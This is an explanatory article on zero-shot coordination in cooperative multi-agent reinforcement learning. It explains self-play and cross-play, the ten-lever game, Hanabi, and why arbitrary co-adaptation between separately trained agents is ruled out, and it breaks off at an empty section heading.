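# Zero-Shot Coordination: What It Requires and Why Arbitrary Co-Adaptation Is Ruled Out

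## Cooperative games, self-play and cross-play

Zero-shot coordination is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn reward in a shared environment. The task is to build agents that cooperate well the first time they meet, even though different designers trained them and could not agree beforehand on how they would play. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem under this name. Its practical example is self-driving cars from different firms, which meet every day in traffic situations that are new to them.

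*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller example. Two robots approach each other, and each can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. If two designers each train a pair of robots together, both pairs will pass smoothly, because the robots in each pair learn to swerve to the same side, but the two pairs may learn different sides. When a robot from one pair meets a robot from the other, they crash half the time. Neither designer would have found this problem by testing only their own pair.

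### The game model

Researchers usually model such tasks as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the environment is in some state, which the agents may not see in full. Each agent receives its own observation and chooses an action based on what it has seen and done so far. The agents' combined actions, along with some chance, determine the next state, and the team receives a single shared reward. Because the reward is shared, no agent can gain at another's expense. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of two robots pushing a box. Sending messages takes time away from pushing, so between messages each robot has to act on its own sensor readings.

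In the notation of Treutlein and colleagues, a Dec-POMDP with finitely many steps consists of

- a set of agents $\{1, \dots, N\}$;
- a finite set of states $S$, and a distribution $b_0$ over the starting state;
- for each agent $i$, a finite set of actions $A_i$, where $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ is a joint action;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state $s'$;
- a shared reward $R(s, a)$;
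- for each agent $i$, a finite set of observations $O_i$, and probabilities $O(o \mid s, a)$ for the joint observation $o$ that follows action $a$ when the environment has reached state $s$;
- a horizon $T$, the last time step.

A policy $\pi_i$ for agent $i$ gives the probability $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i)$ of each action after each history $\tau_i$, where the history lists the agent's own past actions and observations. A joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$ has one policy for each seat in the game. Its expected return is the average total reward that it earns:

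$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Hu and colleagues also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, which doesn't affect anything below. The dependence on history matters much more, because it allows an agent to respond to what its partner did earlier in the same episode. Amato (2024) warns in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

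Finding the best joint policy is computationally hard. Bernstein and colleagues proved that, even with two agents, deciding whether some joint policy reaches a given total reward is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. Amato estimates that an agent with two actions, two possible observations and five steps already has about $2^{32}$ deterministic policies, or roughly four billion. Zero-shot coordination adds a different kind of difficulty, which remains even when the best joint policies are obvious.

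### Two ways to score an agent

Most researchers train cooperative agents together. Amato describes the usual method, centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use any information, including the other agents' policies and the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. Each agent keeps the partner it trained with, so the two policies can adapt to each other in any way that increases their shared reward.

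Hu and colleagues use the term learning rule for a function that takes any game and returns a joint policy for it. Self-play is the simplest such rule. For two agents, it looks for the joint policy with the highest expected return,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi_1, \pi_2),$$

and the self-play score of the result is $J(\pi^*_1, \pi^*_2)$, the return that each agent earns with the partner from its own training run.

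Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. Suppose one run of a learning rule returns $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$ and a second run, with a different random seed, returns $\rho = (\rho_1, \rho_2)$. Pairing the first agent from the first run with the second agent from the second run gives the cross-play score $J(\pi_1, \rho_2)$. With a dozen runs, an experimenter can fill a grid with the scores of all the pairings. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and Hu and colleagues report the mean of the off-diagonal entries as the method's cross-play score.

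Some researchers recommend cross-play as an easier alternative to testing with real strangers. If agents from two runs of the same method cannot work together, they are unlikely to work with agents trained by a different method, and even less likely to work with people. But success in cross-play doesn't show that agents can work with strangers. A program that always took the first option on its list would score perfectly in cross-play if every run used the same list, but it might fail with a partner whose designer had ordered the options differently. Recent work therefore combines cross-play with other tests. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports average cross-play returns on five layouts of Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks prepare and deliver soup. It also tests the same methods with models that imitate people and with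 73 people.

### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues reduce the difficulty to a game with a single move. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they both receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. Nine of the levers have a reward of 1 and the tenth has a reward of 0.9. The game is close to the smallest possible Dec-POMDP, with one state, one step and nothing to observe.

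Self-play solves the game perfectly. A pair can earn the highest possible return, 1, in nine ways, one for each lever that pays 1. Training ends on one of these, so the self-play score is 1.

Now take one agent from each of two separate runs. Nothing in the game favours any of the nine levers over the others, so the accidents of training decide, and each run is equally likely to end on any of them. The chance that both runs end on one particular lever is $\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{9}$, and there are nine levers on which they might agree, so the expected return is

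$$9 \times \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{9} \times 1 = \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.11.$$

Eight pairings in nine earn nothing at all.

Both agents could have earned 0.9 by choosing the only lever with that payoff, which two designers who have never spoken can each identify from the payoffs alone. Choosing it lowers the self-play score by a tenth but raises the cross-play score about eightfold. Hu and colleagues remark that this is the one lever that methods built to maximise self-play return would never choose. They confirmed the arithmetic over 30 random seeds. Self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed with partners from other runs, while agents trained with other-play, the learning rule they propose instead, earned 0.9 in both settings.

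A designer might hope to hedge. Suppose both designers have their agents pull the 0.9 lever with probability $q$, and otherwise pull one of the nine at random. The expected return is then

$$0.9\,q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9},$$

which is $\frac{1}{9}$ at $q = 0$ and 0.9 at $q = 1$. In between it first falls, to just under 0.1 when $q$ is about 0.11, and only then rises. A little hedging is worse than none, and the best either designer can hope for is that both go all the way.

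The 0.9 lever is not a safe option, because it pays only if the partner pulls it too. With a partner from ordinary self-play, it pays nothing. Treutlein and colleagues observe that the best reply to a population of self-play agents is to choose at random among the nine levers that pay 1, which brings the return back to $\frac{1}{9}$. A return of 0.9 therefore depends on the partner's designer also having prepared it to meet a stranger. If all ten levers paid 1, the players would have no way to single one out, and their expected return would be $\frac{1}{10}$.

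### Why self-play works in chess

Self-play became known for its success in two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses. It was central to the programs that surpassed people at Go, and those programs played well even against opponents they had never trained with.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no player can gain by changing their own policy alone. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) states that self-play, if it converges, converges to an equilibrium. The lever game has many equilibria. Any two players who pull the same lever are in equilibrium, even if the reward for that lever is only 0.9, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. Success in cross-play depends on whether the halves of two different equilibria work together.

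In a two-player zero-sum game, policies from different equilibria always form another equilibrium when paired. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) calls this property interchangeability. Every such game has a value $v$, the amount the first player wins on average when both play as well as possible. The first player's policy from any equilibrium wins at least $v$ on average against any opponent, and the second player's policy from any equilibrium concedes at most $v$. So when the two are paired, the first player wins exactly $v$ on average, and neither player can do better by switching policies. Two designers can therefore train separately and use whichever equilibrium each finds first, without needing to know which one the other found.

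Nash's paper also contains a game in which this fails, in effect a harsher version of the lever game with two levers. Each player has two options. Both receive 1 if they match and lose 10 if they don't. Matching on either option is an equilibrium, but if the players follow different equilibria, they mismatch. If two designers' training runs are each equally likely to end on either equilibrium, their agents will score a perfect 1 in self-play but can expect $\frac{1}{2}(1) + \frac{1}{2}(-10) = -4.5$ when paired with each other.

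Garrido-Merchán (2026) writes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that when all agents share one reward, it is clear which joint policies are best, and the remaining problem is getting separate agents to select the same one. He uses cross-play to measure whether they fail to do so, because a curve of average self-play return does not show this failure.

In zero-sum games, an opponent's mistakes also don't hurt the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small game trees. In the zero-sum tree, the agent chooses a branch on which a competent human opponent would hold it to 3, but the human errs and the agent gets 7. In the tree with a shared payoff, the agent chooses a branch worth 8 if the human follows up correctly, but the human errs and both receive 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.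 A partner who follows a different but equally good convention does the same damage without making a mistake.

Self-play still needs some care in zero-sum games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, limits the proof of convergence to zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess and Go, and warns that policies may cycle in games such as poker. Garrido-Merchán adds that where the only equilibrium requires players to randomise, naive self-play circles around it, so the average policy over training converges but the final policy does not. These are difficulties in reaching an equilibrium. Any equilibrium will do in a zero-sum game, but a designer cannot count on this in a cooperative game.

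### Hanabi

The lever game is too small to test learning methods that should work at scale, so many researchers use Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The players try to build one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5, and they score a point for every card in the stacks, up to a maximum of 25. Players see everyone's hand except their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards of that kind in one partner's hand. Each hint uses up one of eight shared information tokens, and the team regains a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when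 someone plays a card out of order. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to identify both the colour and the rank of every card it needs. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. For example, if a partner uses a token to point at a single red card, the card is probably one to play now. Under the published rules a team that loses all three lives scores 0, but many researchers, including Hu and colleagues, let it keep the points it had, so scores from different papers are comparable only when the papers use the same rule.

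## Zero-shot coordination: the task and its assumptions

Hu and colleagues consider several designers whose agents will have to work together in a range of games that are not yet known. The designers cannot coordinate the agents' play beforehand, but they can agree on a learning rule, and the task is to determine which one they should choose.

In zero-shot coordination, the designers may agree on a training rule but not on the policies it produces. This restriction can seem odd, since people who can agree on a rule could presumably also agree on a convention such as driving on the left. Treutlein and colleagues interpret the setup as a model of how people coordinate. The separate training represents two strangers thinking through the same problem independently, and the shared rule represents the broadly similar ways they think.

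### The protocol

With two designers, the task runs as follows.

1. The designers agree on a learning rule before they know which game their agents will play.
2. Each designer implements the rule and runs it on the game, without contact with the other. The result is a joint policy, with one policy for each seat.
3. Each designer keeps the policy for one seat and discards the other.
4. The two remaining policies meet and play a single episode, and the reward from that episode is their score.

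The designer needed the discarded policy only as a training partner, because the real partner was not available. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) add in *Expected Return Symmetries* that the designers are not allowed to agree on random seeds, since two supposedly separate runs could then be copies of each other.

The two seats in a game may involve different jobs, so researchers usually average the cross-play score over both ways of filling them:

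$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi, \rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_1, \rho_2) + J(\rho_1, \pi_2)\right].$$

Write $\sigma$ for a learning rule and $G$ for a game drawn from all those that might come up. The designers are looking for the rule that solves

$$\max_{\sigma}\; \mathbb{E}_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi, \rho \sim \sigma(G)}\left[\mathrm{XP}_G(\pi, \rho)\right],$$

where $\pi$ and $\rho$ come from independent runs of the same rule. Ordinary cooperative learning looks for the best joint policy in one game. Here the search is over rules.

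Averaging over games stops the designers from agreeing on a policy in advance. If they knew the game, they could agree on a "rule" that ignores the payoffs and always returns the same policy, and their agents would coordinate perfectly without having solved anything. Muglich and colleagues exclude a less obvious version of this trick for the same reason, in which the designers tailor a general-looking rule so that it can return only one specific optimal policy of one game.

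### What the designers may assume

The game is common knowledge. Every designer knows its states, actions, probabilities and rewards, knows that the others know them, and so on without end.

The designers share no labels for the parts of the game. One designer's lever 3 may be another's lever 8, so "pull lever 3" could mean a different lever to each of them. Hu and colleagues contrast this with a well-known puzzle in which two friends lose each other in New York and each must guess where the other will go. People can solve it because some places stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. A zero-shot agent can use only the structure of the game.

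Neither designer has any data on the partner, either from watching it play or from records of a group it belongs to.

Finally, each designer can assume that the partner's designer has also prepared for an unfamiliar partner. An agent therefore only has to coordinate with partners whose designers faced the same problem and used the same rule. A zero-shot agent can pull the 0.9 lever only because of this assumption.

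### Before the meeting and during it

The protocol stops designers from fitting their policies to one another before the agents meet, but the agents may adapt to each other freely once play starts. A policy gives an action for every history, so a policy fixed before the episode can still respond to what the partner does. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu et al., 2022) states that agents may adapt to each other in a long episode, but only at test time, within the episode.

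A small game in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. In each of its 16 rounds, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions, A to D. Bob sees her action and either guesses the number or bails out. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong guess loses 1, and bailing out scores 0. Bob learns the true number after each round.

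Alice and Bob need a code that assigns a different action to each number, and all 24 such codes are equally good. If their designers had picked one beforehand, the pair would score 16 out of 16, but the protocol forbids this kind of agreement.

Now suppose Alice picks a code at random when the episode starts and keeps to it, and Bob knows only that she will do so. In the first round a guess would be right one time in four, for an expected return of $\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{4} = -\frac{1}{2}$, so Bob bails out. He then learns the number, and so what that action means for the rest of the episode. He has to bail out at most twice more, when the second and third new actions appear, because he can work out the meaning of the fourth by elimination. He scores 1 in every other round, so the pair earns at least 13 of the 16 points without agreeing on a code.

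The code they end up with is as arbitrary as one the designers might have chosen, but it is legitimate because Bob learned it from Alice's behaviour during the episode, which any partner could have observed. The designers had to share only the general idea that the sender stays consistent and the receiver keeps track.

Treutlein and colleagues stress that in many games a good zero-shot policy has to introduce conventions in this way. They cite a procedure Boutilier published in 1999, in which agents choose at random among the optimal actions until they happen to coordinate. Zero-shot coordination aims to learn rules that produce similarly robust behaviour without a programmer coding it by hand.

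Arbitrary conventions learned in training can make it harder for a new partner to adapt within the episode. Muglich and colleagues call this over-coordination. If Bob had learned one code in training and trusted it completely, he would keep misreading an Alice who used another.

Two recent papers build on the same distinction. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer et al., 2026) trains agents to align their visual attention on salient objects while they interact, which gives them a signal that does not depend on habits from training. It reports better coordination with unknown partners. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) includes forming conventions at test time among the challenges in a set of nine small games for language-model agents.

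### How the task differs from its neighbours

In ad hoc teamwork, an older research problem, an agent has to join a team of strangers and play well with them. A common approach is to collect a population $\Pi$ of training partners and learn a best response to it, that is, the policy with the highest average return across the population. For an agent in the first of two seats, this is

$$\arg\max_{\pi_1}\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho \sim \Pi}\left[J(\pi_1, \rho_2)\right].$$

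In ad hoc teamwork, the partners are given and only the newcomer adjusts. In zero-shot coordination, the designers choose one rule for all the agents, so changing the rule also changes the partners.

The two problems can have different answers. In the lever game, the best response to self-play agents is to pull one of the levers that pay 1, while the best zero-shot policy pulls the 0.9 lever. Cui and colleagues argue that the ad hoc problem should not require an agent to do well with any partner that succeeds in self-play. They write that few Hanabi policies that do well in self-play are also suitable for coordinating with an outsider.

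How well a best response works also depends on which partners were in the training population. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) show this in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* with a two-round game in which both players score 1 each time they pull the same one of ten levers. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled. They trained an agent with five partners, each of which always pulled its own lever. The agent matched its partner by luck one time in five in the first round and always copied it correctly in the second, for an average score of 1.2. With test partners that covered all ten levers, its average fell to 0.6, because it had never learned to follow a partner to the other five. They fixed this by randomly relabeling the levers during training, so that the agent encountered all ten even with only five partners. It then averaged 1.1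 in both training and testing, which is the highest possible average with ten equally likely partners.

A designer may also have some data on the group that the agent will join. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* uses a small sample of the group's behaviour to steer self-play towards its existing convention. If the group always pulls lever 3, a few observations are enough to earn the full reward. Carroll and colleagues take a similar approach with human partners, training a model to imitate people and then training an agent to play well with that model. Hu and colleagues concede that if anyone could predict human behaviour accurately in every situation, coordination with people would reduce to finding a best response. Both methods need data that is unavailable in the zero-shot setting, and what they learn is specific to a particular group in a particular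 game.

### Partners who already have conventions

Most real partners have conventions. Drivers keep to one side of the road, and regular Hanabi players infer much more from a hint than it literally states. Hammond and colleagues object that zero-shot methods produce agents that avoid specialised conventions and therefore fail with partners who use them. If so, these agents may work badly with almost everyone except one another.

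In their Hanabi experiments, they train agents for partners of this kind. As in the lever game, they relabel the colours at random during training, so that a partner with one fixed colour code seems to have many. With six training partners from self-play, this raised the average score with unfamiliar partners of the same type from 13.1 to 15.4 out of 25. The same training lowered scores with partners from off-belief learning, a zero-shot method whose agents take hints at face value. Those agents rely on explicit colour information for about 65 per cent of the cards they play. The relabelled agents had learned to avoid colour hints, because these mean different things to different partners, and Hammond and colleagues suspect that this is why the two did badly together. Training an agent for partners with arbitrary conventions can therefore make it worse with partners that don't use them.

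Defenders of the zero-shot setting can say that it was never meant to match existing conventions. Reasoning alone cannot reveal which side of the road a country has chosen, and a designer who has data on that should use it. Cui and colleagues accept that imitating people is promising wherever enough data exists. But they object that imitation does not explain the principles of coordination that led people to behave as they do, and finding those principles is the purpose of the zero-shot setting.

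They also claim a practical benefit. They trained a series of agents in parallel, in which the lowest played at random and each of the others learned to play well with the one below it. At the same time, they trained the agent they would actually use to work with all the levels. Because the partners kept changing during training, the agents were less likely to pick up arbitrary habits that suited only one partner. This training used no human data. To stand in for human players, they trained a bot to imitate the moves in 208,974 online games of Hanabi, and they report that their agent played better with this bot than earlier zero-shot methods did. Hu and colleagues had already reported, as a preliminary result, that other-play agents scored higher with human players than the best self-play agents of the time.

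These results address only part of the objection. Self-play agents have their own conventions, usually the wrong ones, so the human test suggests that having no convention is better than having a wrong one, but not that it is as good as having the right one. Hanabi is also a favourable case, because a player without conventions can still use the literal content of a hint. In a town where everybody pulls lever 3, an agent that always pulls the 0.9 lever earns nothing, just like a self-play agent that settled on lever 7.

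### When the designers see different games

The assumption of common knowledge is hard to satisfy in practice. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that for trained agents it means that every designer has an exact copy of the same simulator. The designers would have to share code or agree on the simulator's details, which is hard for parties who do not know each other. The paper's example is rescue robots from several manufacturers that arrive in an earthquake zone with different sensors and different understandings of the task.

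Small measurement errors are enough to disrupt coordination in the lever game. Suppose each designer measures the ten payoffs slightly wrongly. No two levers now look equal, and each designer sees one of the nine levers that really pay 1 as the best. If both designers use a rule that picks the lever with the highest measured payoff, their different errors will probably lead them to different levers, and the expected return falls back to about $\frac{1}{9}$. Designers who allowed for the errors could still recognise the 0.9 lever and both choose it.

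Anwar and colleagues make this kind of allowance part of the problem. Nature draws the true game from a known distribution, and each agent receives its own distorted copy. The designers know how games are drawn and distorted, but not which game they are in or what the partner has seen. Anwar and colleagues then fold this situation into one larger game. Its state combines the ordinary state with the true game, which stays fixed throughout the episode and determines transitions and rewards. Each agent's observations include its private copy. Uncertainty about the game is now uncertainty about a hidden state, which a Dec-POMDP already handles. Because everybody knows the rules of the larger game, the designers can apply any existing zero-shot method to it.

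One test is a lever game with three levers, random payoffs, and a 2-point penalty for pulling different levers. In the longer version, the agents play 16 rounds and see each other's previous choice. Self-play agents coordinated poorly with agents from other runs. Agents trained for one fixed level of noise did well with partners that had the same level. When the levels differed, the pair did only as well as if both agents had the worse information.

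Training across many noise levels removed this weakness in the 16-round game. When one agent saw the exact payoffs and the other saw very noisy ones, the pair did about as well as two fully informed agents, apparently because the poorly informed agent learned to follow its partner. In a single-round game, an agent has no chance to follow its partner, and the extra training made little difference.

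The benefit mostly disappeared when only one side had this broader training, so here too both designers have to prepare. Coordination also got worse with more agents, and Anwar and colleagues could not train groups of more than five. The agents tolerated some uncertainty about each other's noise level, and training on a uniform distribution of games worked almost as well as training on the true one. These results are encouraging, although Anwar and colleagues call the work preliminary. Their main comparison is with self-play, so it does not measure how much an ordinary zero-shot method loses when designers see slightly different games. The designers also still need common knowledge of which games are possible and how their information might be wrong.

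### A looser use of the term

Many authors now use "zero-shot coordination" for any cooperation with an unfamiliar partner. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe it as coordination with diverse humans or agents that the agent never met in training. They say the main difficulty is that partners at deployment differ from those in training. Their method generates a wide range of simulated partners and trains an agent to infer where an out-of-sight partner is and what it will do next. They test the agent with 12 unfamiliar partners with their own behavioural preferences. On the most favourable of four layouts, the agent scored 249, against 165.5 for the best competing method.

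Ni and colleagues also treat the task as adapting to unseen teammates. They build a pool of partners, group them by similar behaviour and train a specialist for each group. When a new partner arrives, the agent works out which group the partner resembles and uses that group's specialist. In the number game described above, this did better than a single best response to the whole pool once the pool was large.

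Both papers drop the assumption that the designers agree on a learning rule. The partners in these tests did not come from a shared learning rule, and nobody prepared them for unfamiliar partners. Ni and colleagues define ordinary cross-play but also use a version in which the two agents come from different learning rules. In that version, $\pi$ and $\rho$ in the objective given earlier would no longer come from the same $\sigma$, and the designers would have nothing to agree on. The resulting task is very close to ad hoc teamwork.

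The overlap dates back to at least 2023, when *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, by Du, Leibo and colleagues, placed the work of Hu and colleagues and ad hoc teamwork under a single heading, cooperation with novel partners. Some work still uses the original meaning rather than the looser one. Hayler and colleagues, for example, forbid shared policies but permit prior agreement on a learning rule that does not depend on the game.

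Some work falls between the strict and looser senses of zero-shot coordination. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aims to train an agent that can work with varied and often clumsy human partners, but its problem differs from ad hoc teamwork in requiring that partner behaviour come from the same training process. The method varies the simulated partners by penalising them for entering certain states, which forces them to find other ways to do the task. In one test, four agents have to spread out to four different goals, and there are 24 ways to do so. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners and 77 in cross-play, while agents trained with the new method scored 982 and 957. This result concerns zero-shot coordination in the strict sense, although the motivation comes from the looser one.

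The looser problem is worth studying, and it is closer to what a household robot will face. But it no longer rules out conventions just because they are arbitrary. If most partners in the pool use the same arbitrary code, the best response is to learn it.

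## Arbitrary co-adaptation and the case against it

Treutlein and colleagues say that zero-shot coordination disallows arbitrary co-adaptation, such as joint training. Designers may not adapt to each other the policies that will be paired in the scored episode. Each designer may still adapt a policy to a training partner that is later discarded.

### What counts as arbitrary

Co-adaptation does no harm in a game with a single best way to play. If one of ten levers gave a reward of 2 and the others gave 1, every designer's pair would learn to choose that lever. Co-adaptation becomes harmful when training chooses arbitrarily among equally good ways to play.

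Two policies are arbitrarily co-adapted when they work well together only because of a choice that an independent designer could reproduce only by luck. An independent designer knows the game and the agreed learning rule but nothing else about the partner. The choice has an equally good but incompatible alternative, and no information available to both designers favours either one.

This gives a test. Let one designer start again from the game and the learning rule and make every accidental choice afresh, including the random seed. If the expected score with the old partner falls, the original success depended at least partly on arbitrary co-adaptation. Averaged over many runs of a learning rule $\sigma$ on a game $G$, the loss is the gap between self-play and cross-play:

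$$\Delta(\sigma, G) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \sigma(G)}\left[J(\pi)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi, \rho \sim \sigma(G)}\left[\mathrm{XP}_G(\pi, \rho)\right].$$

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, 2026) interpret a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores as a sign that agents rely too heavily on arbitrary conventions from training. In the lever game with one 0.9 lever, the gap is $1 - \frac{1}{9} = \frac{8}{9}$ for agents trained by self-play and zero for agents trained with a rule that always leads to the 0.9 lever.

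### Four cases

Suppose two designers run ordinary self-play on the lever game with the same code and the same random seed. Their runs are identical, so both agents pull the same lever and earn 1. The seed determines which lever they pull, even though it doesn't name one and neither designer knows in advance which it will be. If one designer switches to a fresh seed, the expected return drops to $\frac{1}{9}$. Coordinating through a shared seed is arbitrary co-adaptation, even though the two runs exchange nothing during training.

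Suppose one designer trains a pair of agents and sends one of the policies to the other designer. The recipient can install that policy or train a new one as a best response to it. Both options work perfectly with the sender's remaining agent, but both fail if the sender repeats the training and the new agents learn to choose a different lever. The recipient's new policy has never trained alongside the agent it will meet, so a rule that bans only joint training would not cover this case.

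"Swerve right" is an agreement that two robot makers could reach in a sentence. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, use a payoff table that fits the situation well:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rows are one robot's actions and columns are the other's. The first two actions represent swerving right and swerving left, and the third represents slowing down. The robots earn 2 if they swerve to matching sides, lose 2 if they swerve to mismatched sides, and earn 1 if either slows down. Robots trained by self-play earn 2 with their training partners and average 0 with strangers. A designer who has only the table can still identify slowing down as the action that earns 1 whatever the partner does, so it passes the test. Swerving right fails, though it would pass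 if every designer knew of a law that required it, because they could all use the law to choose the same side. The strict zero-shot problem excludes such outside facts.

The last case is a hint in Hanabi. The rules require hints to be true, so if a partner says that a card is green, it is green. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls this grounded information. It contrasts this with what a hint conveys when a team has agreed to name a card's colour only if the card is playable, so that "green" also means "play this". A team with a different agreement could use the same hint to mean "save this". Any designer who has read the rules can reproduce the literal meaning, but would have to know the team's agreement to reproduce the extra one.

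Separate runs can agree because their training procedure favours one convention, which makes some cases harder to classify. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with shuffled colours, the form that other-play takes in this game. Separate runs consistently settled on rank hints, and the agents averaged 21.77 points in cross-play. When paired with an agent that had received an extra reward for colour hints early in its training, they averaged only 4.05. If nothing in the game favours rank over colour, the high score came from the shared training set-up, which works somewhat like a shared seed. A gap close to zero between self-play and cross-play scores therefore doesn't prove that a rule is free of arbitrary choices.

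Smaller differences in implementation may matter less. Wolski and colleagues wrote 22 versions of other-play for Yokai, a game that other researchers had proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. The versions differed in details such as the network's initial weights, the number of layers and the learning rate schedule. Eleven produced competent agents. These scored an average of 4.89 with partners from other runs of the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions, which is not a meaningful difference. The result covers only one game and one zero-shot method, and all the versions came from one research team.

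### Why co-adapted agents match only by chance

The main argument for the prohibition has four premises.

1. Different designers build the partners, and neither designer can see what the other's training produced.
2. The game has several equally good conventions.
3. A policy that follows one convention does badly with a partner that follows another.
4. Nothing that the designers share selects one of the conventions.

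It follows that each training run settles on a convention for reasons unrelated to the other run, so the agents match only by chance. Suppose there are $k$ conventions, each run is equally likely to end on any of them, and the pair earns $h$ if the conventions match and $m$ if they don't. The expected return is

$$\frac{1}{k}\,h + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)m.$$

For the lever game, $k = 9$, $h = 1$ and $m = 0$, which gives $\frac{1}{9}$. For the swerving robots, $k = 2$, $h = 2$ and $m = -2$, which gives 0. Longer training can make each pair better at its own convention, but it doesn't change the chance that two pairs have the same one.

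If $n$ agents all come from separate runs, the chance that they share a convention is $1/k^{\,n-1}$, which shrinks as the team grows. Forkel and colleagues trained self-play agents for Hanabi with two to five players. Teams that had trained together averaged more than 24 points at every size, while teams assembled from separate runs averaged 15.45 points with two players, 3.57 with three and about 0.3 with four or five. Scores were lower in larger mixed teams, as the formula implies, but it is too simple to predict the scores themselves because Hanabi conventions have many parts and two agents may agree on some of them.

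The argument applies only where all of its premises hold. A firm that builds every robot in a warehouse can train them together and let them adopt any code. In chess, optimal policies are interchangeable, so they cannot be incompatible.

Conflicting conventions may also do little damage if agents rarely use them. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Hu and colleagues describe two populations of four Hanabi agents each, in which every agent trained with the others in its population. The agents averaged about 23.5 points within a population and about 20 across the two. The populations gave colour hints quite different meanings, but their agents seldom used colour hints, so the conflict did little harm. Hu and colleagues add that these agents were hard for people to play with.

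The formula also applies only when all conventions are equally likely. If convention $i$ comes up with probability $p_i$, two runs match with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. If one of two conventions comes up nine times in ten, that is $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. A bias toward one convention can thus make agents match often without an agreement, but only if both designers' agents have the same bias. It isn't enough for each agent to make the choice that seems natural to it, as Hayler and colleagues saw when two language models each called a different signalling code the natural one.

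### Why the designers may not share the answer

The designers could solve the matching problem with a single message. If the levers had shared labels, "use lever 3" would raise the expected return from $\frac{1}{9}$ to 1. Zero-shot coordination forbids such messages, and explaining why requires a different argument.

A message about lever 3 prevents the failure in one game but does not help with the next. Cars from different firms would need a new message for each new traffic situation. Pedestrians would need the messages too, but they do not see what car makers send each other. The message also would not reveal the general principles of coordination that the zero-shot setting is meant to uncover.

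Sharing the answer would also make the cross-play score useless for choosing between learning rules, since any rule that could find one good joint policy would score perfectly.

A shared convention can be useful outside the game in which it arose. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes work from 2021 by Shih and colleagues, who split an agent's policy into one part for the task and another for the partner's conventions. The part for conventions carried over to other tasks. This helps partners who already know each other, but a new partner still has to learn the conventions.

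The argument about new games and human partners has a more limited conclusion than the argument from chance. It shows only that sharing an answer leaves the research question unanswered, not that sharing one is harmful. It also depends on the hypothesis that rules which let separately trained agents cooperate will help agents cooperate with people.

One objection is that a central authority could impose a convention, as governments have done for which side of the road to drive on. Treutlein and colleagues accept that this may work in some coordination problems. The authority could publish one formula for all games that assigns a number to every policy, and tell designers to train several good policies and keep the one with the highest number. The formula could be arbitrary and still cover games that nobody had thought of when the authority published it.

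This answers the point about new games well, because one message now covers all of them. It also removes the premise that nothing shared selects a convention. Designers who have such an authority should use it. But the formula helps only the designers who receive it and follow it, and people cannot be expected to calculate it in their heads before crossing a road. Nor does it explain how anyone could coordinate without it. Treutlein and colleagues therefore consider an arbitrary formula contrary to the purpose of zero-shot coordination, even where it would be a practical solution. The prohibition defines a research problem and the situations it represents, and is not an argument against conventions set by an authority, such as traffic law.

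### The 2020 Hanabi experiment

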